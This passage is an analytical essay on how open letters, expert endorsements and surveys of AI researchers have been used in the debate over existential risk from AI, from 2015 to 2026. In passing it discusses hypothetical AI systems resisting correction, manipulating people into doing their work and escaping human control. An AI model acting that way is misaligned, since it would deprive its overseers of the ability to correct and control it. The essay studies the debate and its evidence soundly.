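The obvious reply was that Musk, Gates and Hawking were speaking outside their field. Popular Science's *Bill Gates Fears A.I., But A.I. Researchers Know Better* (2015) cast them as an anti-AI "dream team", with money from Musk and Gates and intellect from Hawking. The magazine asked machine-learning researchers whether they were worried and concluded that "genuine" AI researchers were not.

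Ramez Naam, a writer who had managed AI researchers at Microsoft, did the same in Marginal Revolution's *What Do AI Researchers Think of the Risks of AI?*. As far as he knew, none of the three had worked substantially with AI, so he quoted four people who had. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, said the fear confuses intelligence with autonomy, since a smart computer needn't create its own goals. Andrew Ng, chief scientist of the Chinese search company Baidu, said most people he talked to didn't think the field was on a path to sentience.

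Readers who went by job titles would have given Etzioni and Ng equal weight, but only Etzioni raised a real objection. If he was right that useful AI systems never pursue goals, the second step of the argument fails. Ng's point about sentience doesn't affect any of the five steps, because a system can make plans and resist correction without feeling anything.

Critics kept raising the complaint about credentials. When Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak voiced similar fears, TechCrunch's *Stop Fearing Artificial Intelligence* (2015) called him "yet another tech pioneer with no connection to artificial intelligence". In January 2016 the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank in Washington, gave its annual Luddite Award for the year's worst anti-technology idea to "alarmists touting an artificial intelligence apocalypse". They had won 27 percent of a public vote among ten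 nominees, ahead of campaigners against killer robots and states that limited licence-plate readers. According to ITIF (2016), its president, Robert Atkinson, didn't think Musk or Hawking was personally a Luddite and called them pioneers of science and technology. He complained that their warning would frighten policymakers and the public into cutting support for research, an objection to its effects that would hold just as well if the warning were true.

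Most of the field agreed with the critics at that point. Khatchadourian wrote in late 2015 that the people who said AI wasn't a problem tended to work in AI. Even Yoshua Bengio, later one of the best-known signers of warnings, agreed with them. In Popular Science's *Why Artificial Intelligence Will Not Obliterate Humanity* (2015), he worried that "crazy people" who believed the claims of extreme danger might attack researchers like him. But the systems these researchers knew could barely guide robots to open doors, as Khatchadourian noted. Their experience made them good judges of whether danger was near, but it gave them no special insight into what much more capable machines would do.

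### A list to answer the lists

Alexander published his answer in May 2015. He thought journalists kept quoting the same few sceptics, so he listed prestigious AI researchers who took the subject seriously. Each had to be either a full professor at a good school with many highly cited papers or a very well-respected scientist at a big company, and had to have made several strong statements about extreme risk or a near-term "singularity", the point at which machines start to improve themselves beyond human reach. He found ten living researchers, including Russell, DeepMind's co-founder Shane Legg and Richard Sutton, who co-wrote the most-used textbook on reinforcement learning. He added Alan Turing and Turing's wartime colleague I. J. Good, who first described an intelligence explosion.

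The list refutes the claim that no real AI researcher was concerned, though two or three names would have been enough to do that. It can't show how common the concern was, because Alexander looked for people who had it. His criteria were also loose. The roboticist Hans Moravec is on the list because he predicted that robots would surpass humans by 2050, but he welcomed this and thought of the robots as humanity's heirs. Jürgen Schmidhuber, a pioneer of neural networks, had said that Russell's concerns "seem reasonable".

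A commenter objected that people who expect superintelligence are more likely to go into AI, just as people who expect life on Mars are more likely to become astronomers. Alexander replied that critics could distrust AI researchers as biased or distrust everyone else as ignorant, but if they did both they had "successfully ruled out ever trusting anyone". Another commenter pointed out that both groups could be untrustworthy for different reasons. That is logically correct, but a person who believes it should then look at the arguments instead of counting how many people are on each side.

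Alexander did look at them, and the most useful part of his post is his observation that the sceptics mostly wanted a few bright people to start preliminary work and nobody to panic or ban research, and that the worriers wanted the same. Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Facebook and probably the most vocal sceptic, had said that even a very unlikely and distant AI uprising was worth thinking about and designing precautions for. Alexander thought the two camps disagreed about how soon to prepare, and about whether AI might improve too suddenly for anyone to react. Krakovna (2015), in *What AI Researchers Say About Risks from AI*, shared the post with the Future of Life Institute's readers within days, adding that researchers agree that "hype is bad and research into potential risks is good".

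Both sides had now cited prominent people in reply to each other, but who counted as an expert was still an open question. The next year Etzioni tried to settle it with a survey, which Russell and the political scientist Allan Dafoe disputed.

### January 2015: a letter almost anyone could sign

The Future of Life Institute had by then found wording that suited both camps. In early January 2015 it brought about 70 researchers to a hotel in Puerto Rico, with no reporters, to discuss the future of AI. On 11 January it published an open letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015). The signers asked for more research into making AI robust and beneficial, and summed up the aim as "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". They argued that AI was progressing steadily, that its effects on society would probably grow, and that the benefits could be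 huge if people avoided "potential pitfalls". They didn't mention extinction. Only a longer attached document discussed superintelligence, as one topic among many.

Bostrom, Hawking, Musk and Eliezer Yudkowsky signed the letter, as did LeCun, Etzioni and Jensen Huang of Nvidia, who now calls extinction predictions irresponsible. People who feared superintelligence and people who laughed at that fear could both sign in good conscience, so readers could infer almost nothing from a signature about which group the signer belonged to. Alexander nevertheless mentioned in his list that Legg and the other founders of DeepMind had signed the institute's "petition on AI risks".

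Journalists read far more into the letter than it contained. The computer scientist Littman (2015) collected some of the headlines, including "Top Scientists Have an Ominous Warning About Artificial Intelligence". Bart Selman, a Cornell professor who had helped to write the letter, told Popular Science (*An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing Artificial Intelligence*, 2015) that its purpose was partly to calm such fears. He said a takeover by superintelligence was "not that big of a worry for us". Viktoriya Krakovna, one of the institute's founders, was alarmed that reporters wrote about almost nothing else. The magazine blamed lazy reporting and the endless reuse of quotations from Musk and Hawking. The organisers were partly responsible too, since they could have predicted such headlines when they put those two names on a letter about AI months after both men's warnings.

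The letter got what it asked for. Within a week Musk gave the institute $10 million for research. A famous outsider to the field, he now relied on the authority of the experts who had also signed: "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important" (Robohub, *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial*, 2015). By July the institute had chosen 37 research teams to share about $7 million, according to Kumar's *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial* (2015).

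### March 2023: six months' pause

Eight years later, the Future of Life Institute asked for a pause that would cost companies money. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), published about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, called on all laboratories to stop training more powerful systems for at least six months. The pause was to be public and verifiable, and governments were to impose a moratorium if companies didn't agree to one quickly. During the pause, the laboratories and independent experts would write shared safety rules for outsiders to audit. The letter also called for new regulators, watermarks on synthetic media, and liability for harm caused by AI.

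"Pause Giant AI Experiments" contained more reasoning than any of the other three statements. It described companies racing to build "ever more powerful digital minds" that not even their creators could understand, predict or reliably control. It then asked whether people should automate all jobs, develop minds that might replace humans, "risk loss of control of our civilization", or let machines spread propaganda. But the letter mostly assumes that AI systems could do such things, and its support for this is in a footnote citing twelve works, including Carlsmith's.

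Musk, Wozniak and Russell were among the first 1,100 or so signers, along with the historian Yuval Noah Harari and Emad Mostaque, who ran the AI company Stability AI. Staff at the Future of Life Institute had written the text after consulting Bengio, Russell and several nonprofit leaders, and everyone else first saw it when asked to sign. The letter leaked before the institute had a way to verify names, and pranksters added people who had never agreed. Some real signers soon hedged. The institute replied in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that signers didn't have to agree with every point. That was fair, but it left readers unable to tell whether a given professor wanted a six-month pause or just some kind of action.

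The best-informed objection came from people whose work the letter cited. "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" was the first source in its long footnote. In that 2021 paper, Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and two colleagues warned about the harms of large language models, including that people mistake fluent text for understanding. Within days the four published a reply, in which they agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, such as watermarks for synthetic media, and pointed out that they had already proposed similar things. But they thought that fearmongering and hype about "powerful digital minds" overshadowed these recommendations. They cared about harms that were already happening through the exploitation of workers, mass data theft and the concentration of power in a few companies, and they held the people and firms who build and deploy the systems responsible.

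They had good reason to complain about the footnote. Anyone who saw their names beside Bostrom's under the phrase "extensive research" would have thought that they supported the letter's picture of AI, when their paper was partly an attack on it. The institute answered that it was also deeply concerned about discrimination, misinformation and labour, and that present and future harms "are not mutually exclusive". This answers the charge that it didn't care about present harms, but not the charge that talk of digital minds flatters the companies' products.

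No leading laboratory paused. The institute pointed to other results from the same week, when a research centre asked the US Federal Trade Commission to stop new GPT releases and UNESCO called on governments to implement a global framework for ethical AI. But the institute has a stake in the letter's success, and both bodies had campaigned on AI before, so it is unclear how much the letter contributed.

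### May 2023: twenty-two words

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. It contained no reasons or policy proposals.

The statement was deliberately short. Dan Hendrycks, the centre's director, told Meyer that a longer text can bury its main message and that "people might object to small details" (*Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers*, 2023). Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had said that the pause letter lacked technical nuance about where a pause was needed. He signed the new statement, as did Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Hinton, who had left Google a few weeks earlier, and Bengio also signed. IT Brew's *AI CEOs sign statement warning they're ushering in risk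 of extinction* (2023) noted that LeCun, who had shared the Turing Award with them, did not sign.

Most of the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) describes the signers. They included the two most cited computer scientists, people who wrote the standard textbooks on three branches of AI, and a former president of Estonia. The centre claimed that this coalition was "establishing" extinction from AI as one of the world's most important problems, and its headline put the risk "on Scale with Nuclear War". Both claims go too far, because the signers had compared priorities without estimating a risk, and signatures can't establish that AI is dangerous, however many there are.

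Some signers did not claim to judge the technical question. The environmentalist Bill McKibben told Meyer that he had watched the world ignore warnings about the climate 35 years earlier, and hoped it might deal with one of these problems in time. That is a sensible reason to sign, but it concerns how societies treat warnings, and counting McKibben as another expert on AI misunderstands him.

The organisers also had a more modest aim. In their announcement, *Statement on AI Extinction*, they hoped to move the subject further into the "Overton window", the range of ideas that people can raise in public without seeming like cranks. On this view, a statement only has to show that a concern is respectable, while papers and books have to show that it is right. I think this is the best defence of such a statement, and it holds up fairly well, because a list of names is direct evidence of what experts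 believe, though only indirect evidence about AI. The critics of 2015 had claimed that genuine AI researchers weren't worried, and nobody could honestly write that after May 2023.

But when a text gives no argument, its opponents can also choose which argument to attack. In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, published in the magazine *Noema*, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues disputed the idea that more intelligent species "naturally" wipe out less intelligent ones. They replied that the spread of plants in the late Devonian probably helped to kill off many species more intelligent than plants. It's a good example, but Carlsmith's argument doesn't depend on any such law of nature.

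Richards and colleagues argue more convincingly that a superintelligence would want to keep people alive, at least until machines could mine metals, build power plants and make chips without them. Full automation would take a long time, and each step towards it would give humans a chance to notice and intervene. They admit that an AI might manipulate people into doing its work, and they propose concentrating on the manipulation that AI already makes possible. But training people to spot today's scams may not help much against a far more capable manipulator. Still, AI's dependence on people is a reason to expect some warning, and the 22-word statement gave no reason to expect otherwise.

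They also objected to the word "priority", arguing that governments can pass only so many laws and researchers have limited time, so making extinction a global priority would draw attention away from surveillance, disinformation and bias. Bender wrote more bluntly on Twitter that people should worry about the harm companies were doing in the name of AI, not about Skynet, the murderous computer of the *Terminator* films. Whether one worry displaces the other is an empirical question, and neither she nor the essay offered measurements. The essay also notes that leading figures in AI ethics signed neither the pause letter nor this statement. Their absence was a serious weakness if the centre wanted to show that the whole field shared its concern.

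Like the critics of 2015, Richards and colleagues appealed to how many researchers were on their side. They suspected that most AI researchers would oppose halting all AI research or bombing data centres, and inferred that most don't really believe in the danger. But a person can believe a danger is real and still think bombing is a terrible response to it. The two sides again had similar credentials. Three of the essay's four authors worked at Mila, the institute Bengio founded in Montreal, and the fourth, Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google, had signed the January 2015 letter.

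### October 2025: a prohibition

The Future of Life Institute's statement from the fourth quarter of 2025 was nearly as short, at 30 words, but made by far the strongest demand of the four. The signers called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that it can be done safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". A short preamble listed worries from job losses to extinction without arguing for any of them.

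Hinton, Bengio, Russell and Wozniak signed again, but the news coverage was mostly about Prince Harry and Meghan, Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice, and Mike Mullen, a retired chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff. Few of them have any technical standing. Their signatures are hardly evidence about AI, though they are evidence that someone who wants a ban could find allies in both American parties. That matters to a politician, but it should matter much less to a listener who wonders whether the danger is real.

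Experts warned of a danger in the earlier statements, but under this wording their agreement would also decide when the ban ends. LeCun and Bengio have disagreed about the danger for years, so somebody would have to rule on how many dissenters a "broad" consensus can include. They would also have to settle in law who counts as a scientist, a question close to the 2015 dispute over who was a genuine AI researcher.

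No government has imposed the prohibition. The institute kept collecting signatures, and in March 2026 it published another statement, the Pro-Human AI Declaration.

### What a signature is worth

Set side by side, the four statements show what organisers pay for a long list of names.

| Statement | What it asked for | Signatures | Did the heads of leading AI labs sign? |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2015 | More research on robust and beneficial AI | 11,251 | Yes, all three founders of DeepMind |
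| March 2023 | A six-month pause in training the largest models | 31,810 | Not those of OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic |
| May 2023 | Treating extinction from AI as a global priority | Over 350 at its release | Yes, those of all three |
| October 2025 | A ban on developing superintelligence | 134,015 | None of the three |

The totals are hard to compare. Anyone could add a name to the institute's letters online, while the Center for AI Safety confirmed each signer by email or personal contact. The last column is more informative. It shows that the heads of the leading labs signed when the text asked nothing specific of them and did not sign when it asked them to stop something. At least for these signers, the lack of a demand made the difference. People usually explain the success of the May 2023 statement by its brevity, but the October 2025 statement was only eight words longer. Meyer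 noticed the lack of a demand at the time and drew an unflattering conclusion about the lab heads' motives.

A vague text attracts more signers because people with very different beliefs can accept it. A 1 percent chance that AI kills all eight billion people amounts to 80 million deaths on average, easily enough to make the risk a priority alongside pandemics. Someone who puts the chance that low can therefore sign the statement of May 2023 alongside someone who thinks extinction is likely.

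A vague open letter may well be weaker evidence than a precise one, even if many more experts sign it. Suppose organisers approach 1,000 experts with a precise and alarming text that 10 percent would sign if the danger were real and only 2 percent if it weren't. Each signature has a likelihood ratio of 5, so a single one would raise a listener's estimate of the probability that the danger is real from 5 percent to about 21 percent. Now suppose they offer a vague text that 60 percent would sign if the danger were real and 40 percent if it weren't. If the danger is real, they collect 600 names instead of 100, but each has a likelihood ratio of only 1.5, and a single one would raise the same listener's estimate from 5 percent to about 7 percent. The extra 500 names could make up for this if the experts had reached their views independently, but they mostly haven't.

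The vague text can still be reasonable, because an organiser who wants to show that a worry is respectable needs many eminent names but doesn't need precision. It becomes a problem when someone then cites the same names as proof of a more precise claim, as the Center for AI Safety did in its own headline on the day of release.

### Praise for a book that argues

In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, both of MIRI, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They meant the title literally. They make much the same argument as Carlsmith, with far more confidence. To explain why training would leave AI systems with goals that nobody chose, they compare it to evolution. Evolution favored ancestors who ate energy-rich food, but people later invented sweeteners that taste good and contain hardly any energy. A reader can accept the story about sweeteners and still doubt that training an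 AI resembles evolution closely enough for the conclusion to follow.

The publishers promoted the book with praise from the actor Stephen Fry and from Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the US Federal Reserve, much as Bostrom's institute had promoted *Superintelligence*. Neither man is an authority on machine learning. But while a signature under a single sentence gives people nothing further to read, a blurb invites them to read 250 pages of argument, which they can judge without relying on Fry or Bernanke.

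Buyers who see only the cover may still assume that the endorsers agree with the title, but at least one didn't. Jack Shanahan, a retired general and the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, wrote in his endorsement that he was sceptical that AI was heading towards human extinction. He said this might be a failure of imagination on his part, and recommended the book anyway.

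## How surveys of AI researchers became a headline number

Neither Scott Alexander's list of worried AI researchers nor the journalists' lists of calm ones could show how common the worry was. In March 2016 Oren Etzioni tried to find out. At his request the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, sent an anonymous survey to 193 of its fellows, most of whom have at least ten years of significant work in the field. According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* (2019), the only question was when we will achieve superintelligence as Nick Bostrom defines it. Eighty fellows (41 percent) replied. None expected it within ten years, 7.5 percent expected it in 10 to 25 years, 67.5 percent chose "more than 25 years" and 25 percent chose "never".

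Etzioni published the results in MIT Technology Review, with a headline saying that the experts don't think superintelligent AI is a threat to humanity. He reasoned that 25 years is "beyond the foreseeable horizon", which would mean more than nine in ten fellows saw no foreseeable danger. He also complained that Bostrom's main data on when human-level AI would arrive came from surveys, and that gloomy predictions often leave out benefits such as fewer medical errors and car accidents.

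Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell answered in MIT Technology Review's *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. They pointed out that Etzioni had never asked the fellows about a threat. Russell had taken the survey and chosen "more than 25 years", so Etzioni had counted him as unconcerned, even though he was one of the best-known people worried about the risk. A danger can be serious and still be decades away, as climate change was when scientists first warned of it. Dafoe and Russell also thought Etzioni had missed why Bostrom's book had such an effect. Bostrom explained why a superintelligence might do enormous harm and why people should prepare early, and he wrote that his argument didn't depend on a breakthrough being near.

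They were right about the survey. Etzioni could have argued that it is too early to do useful work on such a distant problem, a respectable view, but he hadn't asked the fellows about that either. In his response that November, he apologised for having quoted an anonymous fellow who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump. He repeated that scientists should assess claims about AI risk with data, but didn't explain how his own data was relevant to the risk.

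### The survey in Bostrom's book

Dafoe and Russell then appealed to numbers of their own. They wrote that Bostrom had surveyed the 100 most cited AI researchers, and that more than half of the respondents saw at least a 15 percent chance that human-level AI would be bad or extremely bad for humanity. But only 29 of the 100 had replied, so "more than half" could mean 15 people. The figure also combines existential catastrophe with outcomes that are merely "on balance bad", which presumably include lasting mass unemployment.

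Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, give the full results. In 2012 and 2013 they asked four groups to divide 100 percent among five possible long-run effects of human-level AI. These are the average answers for the two worst:

| Group | Replies | On balance bad | Existential catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 17% | 18% |
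| Conferences on artificial general intelligence | 72 of 111 | 12% | 24% |
| Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 of about 250 | 13% | 6% |
| The 100 most cited AI researchers | 29 of 100 | 13% | 8% |
| All | 170 of 549 | 13% | 18% |

Müller and Bostrom concluded that "the experts" put the probability of a bad or extremely bad outcome at 31 percent. But about two-thirds of their respondents came from conferences that the two men had organised or hosted, and those respondents gave about 35 percent. The other two groups, which work mostly on technical AI, gave about 20 percent. So the overall figure depends heavily on how many people from each group replied.

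They worried about the people who hadn't replied. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and long-standing critic of AI, had told them the questionnaire was biased and a waste of time. They picked 28 other non-respondents at random and pressed them by personal email to answer. Three did, too few to show what the rest thought.

### What AI Impacts asked

AI Impacts, a research group that has also published objections to the case for AI risk, has since run much larger surveys. Its lead researcher, Katja Grace, selects participants by whether they recently published at leading AI conferences, so nobody has to judge who is eminent enough. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) describes the 2022 and 2023 surveys. In 2022 the group invited a random half of the authors from two machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, and 738 people, or 17 percent of those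 invited, took part. In 2023 it invited all the authors it could reach from six venues, offered each of them $50, and got 2,778 responses, a rate of 15 percent.

Respondents first had to assume that "high-level machine intelligence" will exist at some point, meaning machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They then divided 100 percent among five long-run outcomes, of which the worst was "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Later in the survey they received one of three more direct questions, chosen at random. The simplest asked for the probability of "future AI advances causing human extinction", or of "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". A second version named a cause, "human inability to control future advanced AI systems". A third, new in 2023, was the simple question with the words "within the next 100 years" added.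 The results for 2023 were:

| Question | Answers | Median | Share giving 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely bad outcome, assuming high-level machine intelligence | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |
| Extinction or disempowerment from AI | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| The same, from inability to control AI | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| The same, from AI within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |

The answers behind the medians vary widely. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, reports that the middle 90 percent of answers to the simple question ranged from 0 to 70 percent, and the mean was 16.2 percent. The mean for the "extremely bad" outcome was 9 percent. This is odd because people answering that question were told to assume the most dangerous kind of AI, so if anything the mean should be higher. Perhaps people assign less to the worst outcome when they must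 divide 100 percent among five outcomes.

The median estimate was 10 percent for extinction through loss of control over AI but 5 percent for extinction from AI in general. This is inconsistent, because losing control is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction. The same thing had happened in the 2022 survey. *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (Grace 2022) suggests that it happened because different people got the two questions and the median lies close to the divide between 5 and 10 percent. The larger survey fits this explanation. In it, 51 percent of those asked about control gave an estimate of at least 10 percent, compared with 47 percent of those asked the general question. That gap could easily be chance, but it puts one median just above the divide and the other just below it. A writer who picks the question about control can therefore report twice the risk, although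 the two groups gave nearly the same answers.

### From 162 answers to "half of AI researchers"

The most repeated claim came from the 2022 survey, in which 162 people answered the question about control and 81 of them put the chance at 10 percent or more. The technology critic Tristan Harris made this the main argument of a popular talk, and his website stated that half of AI researchers see at least a 10 percent chance of humans going extinct because they can't control AI. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute wrote much the same in *Time*. In the *New York Times*, Yuval Noah Harari attributed the answers to over 700 top academics. Sundin collected these examples in *No, 50% of AI researchers don't believe there is a 10% risk* and objected to all of them.

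Each retelling lost a detail. The 81 people had given a probability for extinction or severe disempowerment, but Harris and Tegmark mentioned only extinction. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace lists this ambiguity among the survey's most serious weaknesses, since some respondents wrote that they had other catastrophes in mind. "Half of the respondents" also became "half of AI researchers". Harari mistook the number of people who answered the whole survey for the number who answered one question.

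Sundin also accused them of choosing the question with the higher median, which is true but matters less than it seems. The question about extremely bad outcomes had 559 answers that year, and 48 percent of them were at 10 percent or more. Harris could have made nearly the same claim from the bigger sample. (He couldn't have done so a year later, when the share fell to 38 percent.)

Harris's audience was also asked whether they would board an aeroplane if half of its engineers gave it a 10 percent chance of crashing. Sundin replied that nobody has a blueprint for AI, and that surveying its researchers is more like asking the Wright brothers about the safety of a jumbo jet. The Wrights would have known more about it than most people, but their answer would not have been reliable enough to base decisions on.

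Accounts of the 2023 survey gave different figures and sometimes misdescribed them. Gizmodo's *Researchers Say There's a 5% Chance That AI Will Cause Human Extinction* presented the median estimate as a collective conclusion. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) quotes a mean of 14.4 percent, from the question about the next 100 years, and calls it extinction risk. Pillay (2024), in a profile of Grace for *Time*, wrote that AI researchers "all agree" on the need to prioritise safety research, although only 70 percent of those surveyed had said society should prioritise it more.

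The same data could also have supported a reassuring headline. Sixty-eight percent of respondents thought a good outcome was more likely than a bad one, and 55 percent of those asked about people's concerns over AI risk attributed them largely or almost entirely to misunderstandings of AI research.

### Did only 4 percent answer?

Sundin's main objection was that AI Impacts had contacted 4,271 people and only 162 had answered the question about control, a response rate of 4 percent. This understandably but mistakenly counts people who were never shown the question as having declined to answer it. AI Impacts assigned most of its questions to random subsets of respondents to keep the survey short, and over 90 percent of the people who saw any given question answered it. Asking fewer people makes the result less precise, with a margin of error here of about 8 percentage points either way, but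 doesn't bias it. In 2023 four times as many people answered the same question, and the result was almost the same.

The relevant figure is therefore the share of invited people who took part at all, 738 of 4,271, or 17.3 percent. For a question near the end it is probably a little lower, since just 536 people finished the survey in 2022. Even 17.3 percent leaves a great deal open. If half of the respondents gave at least 10 percent, the lowest possible share among everyone invited comes from assuming that no non-respondent would have done so, and the highest from assuming that all of them would:

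lowest: 0.173 × 0.5 ≈ 0.09

highest: 0.173 × 0.5 + 0.827 ≈ 0.91

The true share could lie anywhere from about 9 to 91 percent. The 2023 survey was larger, but its response rate was slightly lower, so its range is slightly wider, about 8 to 93 percent. A larger sample reduces errors due to chance, but it doesn't show what people who didn't respond think.

A more realistic possibility than either extreme is that concerned researchers were more likely to respond. If they were *k* times as likely to respond as the others, and half of the respondents were concerned, the true share of concerned researchers is 1/(1 + *k*). That share is 33 percent if they were twice as likely to respond, 25 percent if they were three times as likely, and 5 percent only if they were 19 times as likely. Harris's "half" could therefore be badly wrong, but it's hard to see how concern could be confined to a tiny fringe.

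### The people who didn't reply

In August 2022, Zach Stein-Perlman, who had worked on the survey, wrote in the comments on *2022 AI expert survey results* that he didn't think the team had any data on selection bias and couldn't think of a good way to measure it.

A year later Grace and colleagues looked up 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents in public sources. People in industry were 61 percent as common among the respondents as among the non-respondents, and women were 66 percent as common. Researchers with over 1,000 citations were 69 percent as likely as average to respond, and people in Asia were 84 percent as likely. These gaps probably don't distort the result much. Academics and people in industry gave the same median, and highly cited researchers were about as worried as everyone else. Respondents who had studied in Asia gave a higher median, 10 percent, so a larger share of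 them would have raised the overall figure.

But people with the same job and citation count can still disagree about AI, so this comparison can't rule out a bias in opinions. AI Impacts tried to prevent such a bias by describing the topic in its invitations only as "the future of AI progress". Human extinction first came up on the third page of the survey. About 15 percent of the people who opened the survey left without answering anything, but 95 percent of those who answered at least one question reached the end, so few of them can have quit because of the extinction questions.

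AI Impacts has a better argument than any of these, based on the respondents who reported having thought little or very little about the social effects of machines smarter than humans. They are unlikely to have taken part out of concern about AI risk, and their median was also 5 percent. This makes it very doubtful that enthusiasts produced the result. The argument is less convincing about people who don't respond because they find the subject silly, as Dreyfus did, since they would be missing from both groups.

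Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the society that Etzioni had surveyed, read the questions and declined to take part, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. He thought many of them were written from the perspective of an "AI-doomer", and he objected to having to assume that high-level machine intelligence will exist. That objection is fair for the question on extremely bad outcomes, but the three direct questions don't require the assumption, and their results were no lower. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part and regretted it, because the questions about extinction didn't name any mechanism. Margaret Mitchell of Hugging Face ignored the invitation, as she generally does when strangers ask her to do extra work. She also noticed that AI Impacts had left out the main conferences on AI ethics. "AI researchers" in these headlines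 therefore means people who publish on how to build AI, and mostly excludes those who study its present harms.

Critics also pointed to AI Impacts' funders, some of whom have supported campaigns about existential risk. Grace answered that she had written one of the best pieces on the counterarguments. Funders' interests are a reason to check a survey, and readers can check this one because her team registered its analysis in advance and published the questions and data.

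### What the respondents know about AI safety

None of these surveys asked whether people knew the arguments, but Field's did. Many of his respondents, most of them academics, had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew it only by name. The same was true of the alignment problem for 33 percent and of scalable oversight (ways to supervise AI systems more capable than their supervisors) for 58 percent. (The puzzling 21 percent in his abstract is the share who knew instrumental convergence well or fairly well.) For comparison, 2 percent didn't know logistic regression, a basic statistical method, and 41 percent didn't know Markov random fields, a more specialised one.

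Field found that respondents' views tended to fall into two groups. Some saw AI as a controllable tool that won't have its own goals and can be switched off, and they thought talk of catastrophe was overstated. Others saw it as an agent that people might fail to control. Of those who knew scalable oversight well or fairly well, 15 percent agreed that we can always just turn off AIs that behave badly, compared with 41 percent of the rest. Field blames much of the scepticism on ignorance of the research, but the correlations are weak. Familiarity with instrumental convergence explains only about 5 percent of the variation in whether people thought the risks overstated (the correlation is −0.23). Worried respondents also knew slightly less about practical machine learning, so a sceptic could equally blame their worry on ignorance.

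The two bundles also overlap. While 77 percent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, 43 percent agreed that such risks are generally overstated. If the same people answered both questions, at least 20 percent must have agreed with both statements. The two views are consistent, but neither Etzioni's headline nor Harris's would fit someone who holds both.

Field also tested whether arguments change experts' minds. Respondents rated nine statements, read one of four texts assigned at random, and rated the statements again. The texts were Russell's short explanation of the alignment problem, an older warning about technology by the computer scientist Bill Joy, a vivid near-future scenario by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, and a control, a *Wired* article on AI that mentioned neither superhuman AI nor extinction. Readers liked Russell's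 text best. Opinions moved slightly towards concern, but no text had a statistically significant effect. Field takes this as a sign that the two worldviews are robust, but the experiment may just have been too small. Only 87 people got past the reading, about 22 per text, so only a large effect would show up. Several respondents were also safety researchers from the fellowship that paid for the study, and they had little room to become more worried.

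### Newer numbers

Newer surveys have mostly not improved on the 2023 data. A 2025 survey of AI researchers by O'Donovan and colleagues had about 50 percent more respondents than the 2023 survey, but AI Impacts notes that only 4 percent of those invited replied. AI Impacts ran its own survey again in 2024, but in late 2025 it still described the results as coming soon. So people who quote the 5 percent figure today are usually quoting opinions from October 2023.

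An event on AI risk at Harvard shows how self-selection affects survey results, since few people attend such an event unless they already believe in the danger. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience's mean answer before the event was 50.5 percent, compared with 16.2 percent for AI researchers asked nearly the same question.

In November 2026 Kauk asked 241 language models AI Impacts' question. Their median answer was 10 percent, and the middle 90 percent of models answered between 3.5 and 15.8 percent, a far narrower range than the researchers gave. The models referred to surveys, experts or the like in 18 percent of their explanations. Kauk concludes that the answers are probably not independent judgements and plausibly reflect an average of what people have written. Someone who reads the survey result in the news and asks a chatbot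 for a second opinion may well get an answer that draws on the same survey.

### Does building AI make someone an expert on where it leads?

Even if the respondents represented their field perfectly, their guesses might be unreliable. Grace and colleagues warn that the respondents are experts in AI research, not in forecasting, and their answers do seem inconsistent. As a group, they gave a 50% chance that machines could do every *task* better and more cheaply than humans by 2047, but did not give the same chance for every *occupation* until 2116. An occupation is roughly a set of tasks, so the two dates should be close, but they are 69 years apart. Only a tenth of respondents had thought a great deal about the social effects of such machines, and the survey took about 16 minutes.

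It isn't clear whether more thought makes people more worried. On the direct questions, people who had thought a lot gave a median of 9 percent, compared with 5 percent for those who had thought little. One table in the paper shows a far bigger difference for extremely bad outcomes: 71 percent of those who had thought a lot gave more than 10 percent, against 34 percent of the others. But the next table lists a median of 5 percent for both groups, so the two tables can't both be right. People who are already worried also have more reason to think about the subject.

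Researchers may also not act on the probabilities they give in surveys. *Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk* described the public behaviour of machine-learning researchers as "wildly out of step" with half of them seeing a 10 percent chance that their work ends in catastrophe. A commenter doubted that the survey data supported this, partly because the author seemed to treat the answers as all-things-considered beliefs.

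After her first survey, in which most respondents blamed concerns about AI risk on misunderstandings, Grace (2017) sensibly deferred to AI researchers on technical questions but not on social ones. She wrote that it would be "truly shocking" if she were right and they were wrong about the state of the art or how easily it could advance, so she concluded that general AI was probably further away than she had thought. But she wasn't too troubled when they disagreed with her about unemployment or whether AI would rule over people, since these are questions about society that social scientists haven't settled either.

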